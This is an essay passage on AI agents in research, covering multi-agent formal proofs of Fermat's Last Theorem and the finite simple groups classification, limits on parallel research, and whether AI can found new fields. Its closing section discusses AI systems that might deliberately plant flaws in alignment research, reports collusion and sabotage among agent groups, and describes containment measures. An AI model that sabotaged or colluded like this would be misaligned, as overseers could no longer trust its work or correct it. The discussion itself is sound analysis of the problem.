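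AI systems are getting better at making research decisions too. The Next Web describes an experiment that tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about the next step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. However, choosing the next step within a project is easier than choosing which project to pursue.

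### Large proofs in days

The clearest public evidence about large groups of AI agents doing research comes from mathematics. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete formal proof of a theorem that mathematicians had taken more than 350 years to prove. Dozens of agents wrote the formal proof in 11 days, with some direction from one researcher. The proof contains 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

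Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of the proof, which linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on. An agent could see which statements were ready to work on and prove one without editing anyone else's files.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports a repeat of the task with 1,000 agents, one of them the leader. This team used a general-purpose database instead of the special platform and finished in 28.7 hours. It also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of team size.

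Still, the figures suggest how much the extra agents helped. The work took about a ninth of the time and a third of the text, so the team wrote about three times as fast as the first one, although it had at least ten times as many agents. Some agents may have spent much of their time waiting for others or for the computer to check their work. The rest of the time saved came from needing less text, which was probably due more to the better model and the supplied results than to the number of agents.

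The company Axiom Math worked on a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians had written it over several decades, in more than 500 articles and roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directing dozens of agents formalised it in 24 days, resolving 34 noteworthy departures from the published record and producing one new result in group theory. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) shows the initial blueprint that the agents received, so someone had divided up the problem before they started.

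About a week later, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* turned a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into a library that people and AI agents can use in new proofs. All of this is consolidation, and it is going far faster than it used to. Mathematicians took until the mid-1960s to fill most of the gaps in Shannon's 1948 proofs. Agents like these might now do that in weeks.

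### Limits to parallel research

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at the nonprofit Epoch AI, argues that each doubling of the number of researchers eventually speeds up progress by less than the one before. Economists usually assume that every doubling speeds it up by the same proportion. Two teams that write the same paper add no more than one team does, whereas a second identical robot factory doubles the number of robots made. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test each improvement before going on to the next.

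His idea can be written as

E = min(R, P)

where R is the amount of research labour and equipment available, P is the most that current methods can use at once, and E is the amount that actually contributes. Suppose that a field's tools can coordinate 1,000 agents. Going from 100 agents to 1,000 raises E tenfold, but going from 1,000 to 30,000 adds nothing until somebody improves the tools. The Fermat experiments ran into a limit of this kind. When agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own virtual machine raised the limit.

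The effect of automating research then depends on how fast P grows. If P keeps up with R, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If P grows more slowly than R but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

Trammell gives two reasons why P is limited. First, some experiments have steps that must be done in order, and faster computers can shorten that sequence but more computers cannot. Second, researchers must avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine them. AI agents should find this easier than people do, because a new copy starts with everything the old one knew. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this. Better tools can raise his limit, so it is less rigid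 than Soares's.

AI could shorten serial steps as well as add parallel labour. In the search model used earlier, a hundred independent researchers take 33.6 years on average to complete four serial steps. If AI cut the minimum time for each step from eight years to one, they would take 5.6 years. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a hundred copies amounted to only five independent searches, they would take 36 years even with the one-year minimum, slightly longer than the human researchers take without AI. To finish sooner, the copies would also have to search faster. At ten times the speed, they would take about seven years.

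Trammell thinks the similarity among members of AI teams is a severe limitation today. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects that developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

The evidence so far does not show a nearby limit. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. But METR was studying improvements in AI capabilities, where researchers can measure success quickly. Trammell concedes that hardly anyone has measured how P grows. He suggests giving progressively larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents begin to duplicate work. The problem could be, for example, making the training of a small language model more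 efficient.

Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* proposes comparing small, isolated teams of AI agents with large, connected ones. Such experiments would record failures as well as successes, which the historical cases cannot do. However, groups of people might behave differently from AI agents.

### Stated problems and new fields

AI systems also solved famous open problems in 2026. In October, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI. The same month, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced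 solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes.

These results show that AI can do much more than routine work, but they address problems that people had already stated, as Hilbert did in 1915 when he took up Einstein's problem. In mathematics, a computer can then check the answer. For information theory, population genetics and general relativity, the hard part was asking the question in a useful form, and alignment researchers still disagree about what "aligned" means.

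Djajadikerta doubts that current AI can do this harder part. He argues that models learn to predict data in whatever terms people used to record it. For example, the physician William Farr found that cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London were highest on low ground and blamed bad air. A model trained on his records could have predicted the next outbreak well, but the records contained nothing about organisms in water. In a more recent experiment, a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted orbits accurately without learning a law of gravity. Djajadikerta fears what he calls hypernormal science, in which predictions keep improving while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of question.

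One of his examples counts against his argument. He says a model trained on breeders' records would never discover the gene as a separate unit of inheritance, but Mendel inferred such units from counts of peas. Mendel designed the crosses himself, though, and AI agents can now run experiments too. The argument therefore applies better to systems that only fit existing data than to agents that can choose what to measure.

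Djajadikerta also cites a study of 41 million papers that found that scientists who use AI publish more but together cover a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower. The study describes how people have used AI, and agents told to explore unpopular ideas might widen that range. But unfamiliar ideas are hard for both AI systems and reviewers to judge, because the available standards come from the existing framework. No public result from 2026 settles whether AI can found a field, and if an AI had founded one, historians would probably need years to recognise it.

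### Trusting the systems to be aligned

Using AI systems for alignment research creates a problem that the historical sciences did not have. A misaligned AI system might leave a flaw in research that looks sound, either deliberately or because its training rewarded convincing answers over correct ones. Planck's colleagues had to worry about faulty detectors, but those faults did not depend on what the physicists would find convincing.

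Martin and colleagues could let 1,000 agents work on Fermat's theorem because a computer checked every proof. No program can check a claim that a new training method will keep a much stronger model safe, because nobody has written down exactly what the program would have to test. Martin and colleagues also cut the agents off from the internet, screened each command before it ran and reviewed the team's actions afterwards. These precautions limit what agents can do to other systems, which matters because Anthropic found collusion and sabotage in groups of agents.

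Errors could also build up if each generation of AI helps to align the next. If each generation had a 5 per cent chance of passing on a serious flaw that nobody notices, the chance of this happening at least once in ten generations would be about 40 per cent. The real figure is unknown, and later generations might find earlier flaws. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's concern that, if AI systems fully took over their own improvement, rare cases of misalignment could become "more frequent but less understood". The company was least certain about whether anyone could solve alignment under those conditions.

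If people have to check the work themselves, it has to wait while they read it, and extra agents cannot shorten that wait. Experts needed months to verify the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Different AI models could check one another, but they may share mistakes if they learned from similar data. Checking is less of a problem in capabilities research, because developers can measure whether a new model performs better. AI labour may therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, even if companies give both the same resources.

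The safest tasks to hand over are those where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, such as proofs, repeatable experiments and searches for errors in published work. Deciding whether a definition of safety leaves out something important is much harder to check, and a founding theory of alignment would have to get that right.
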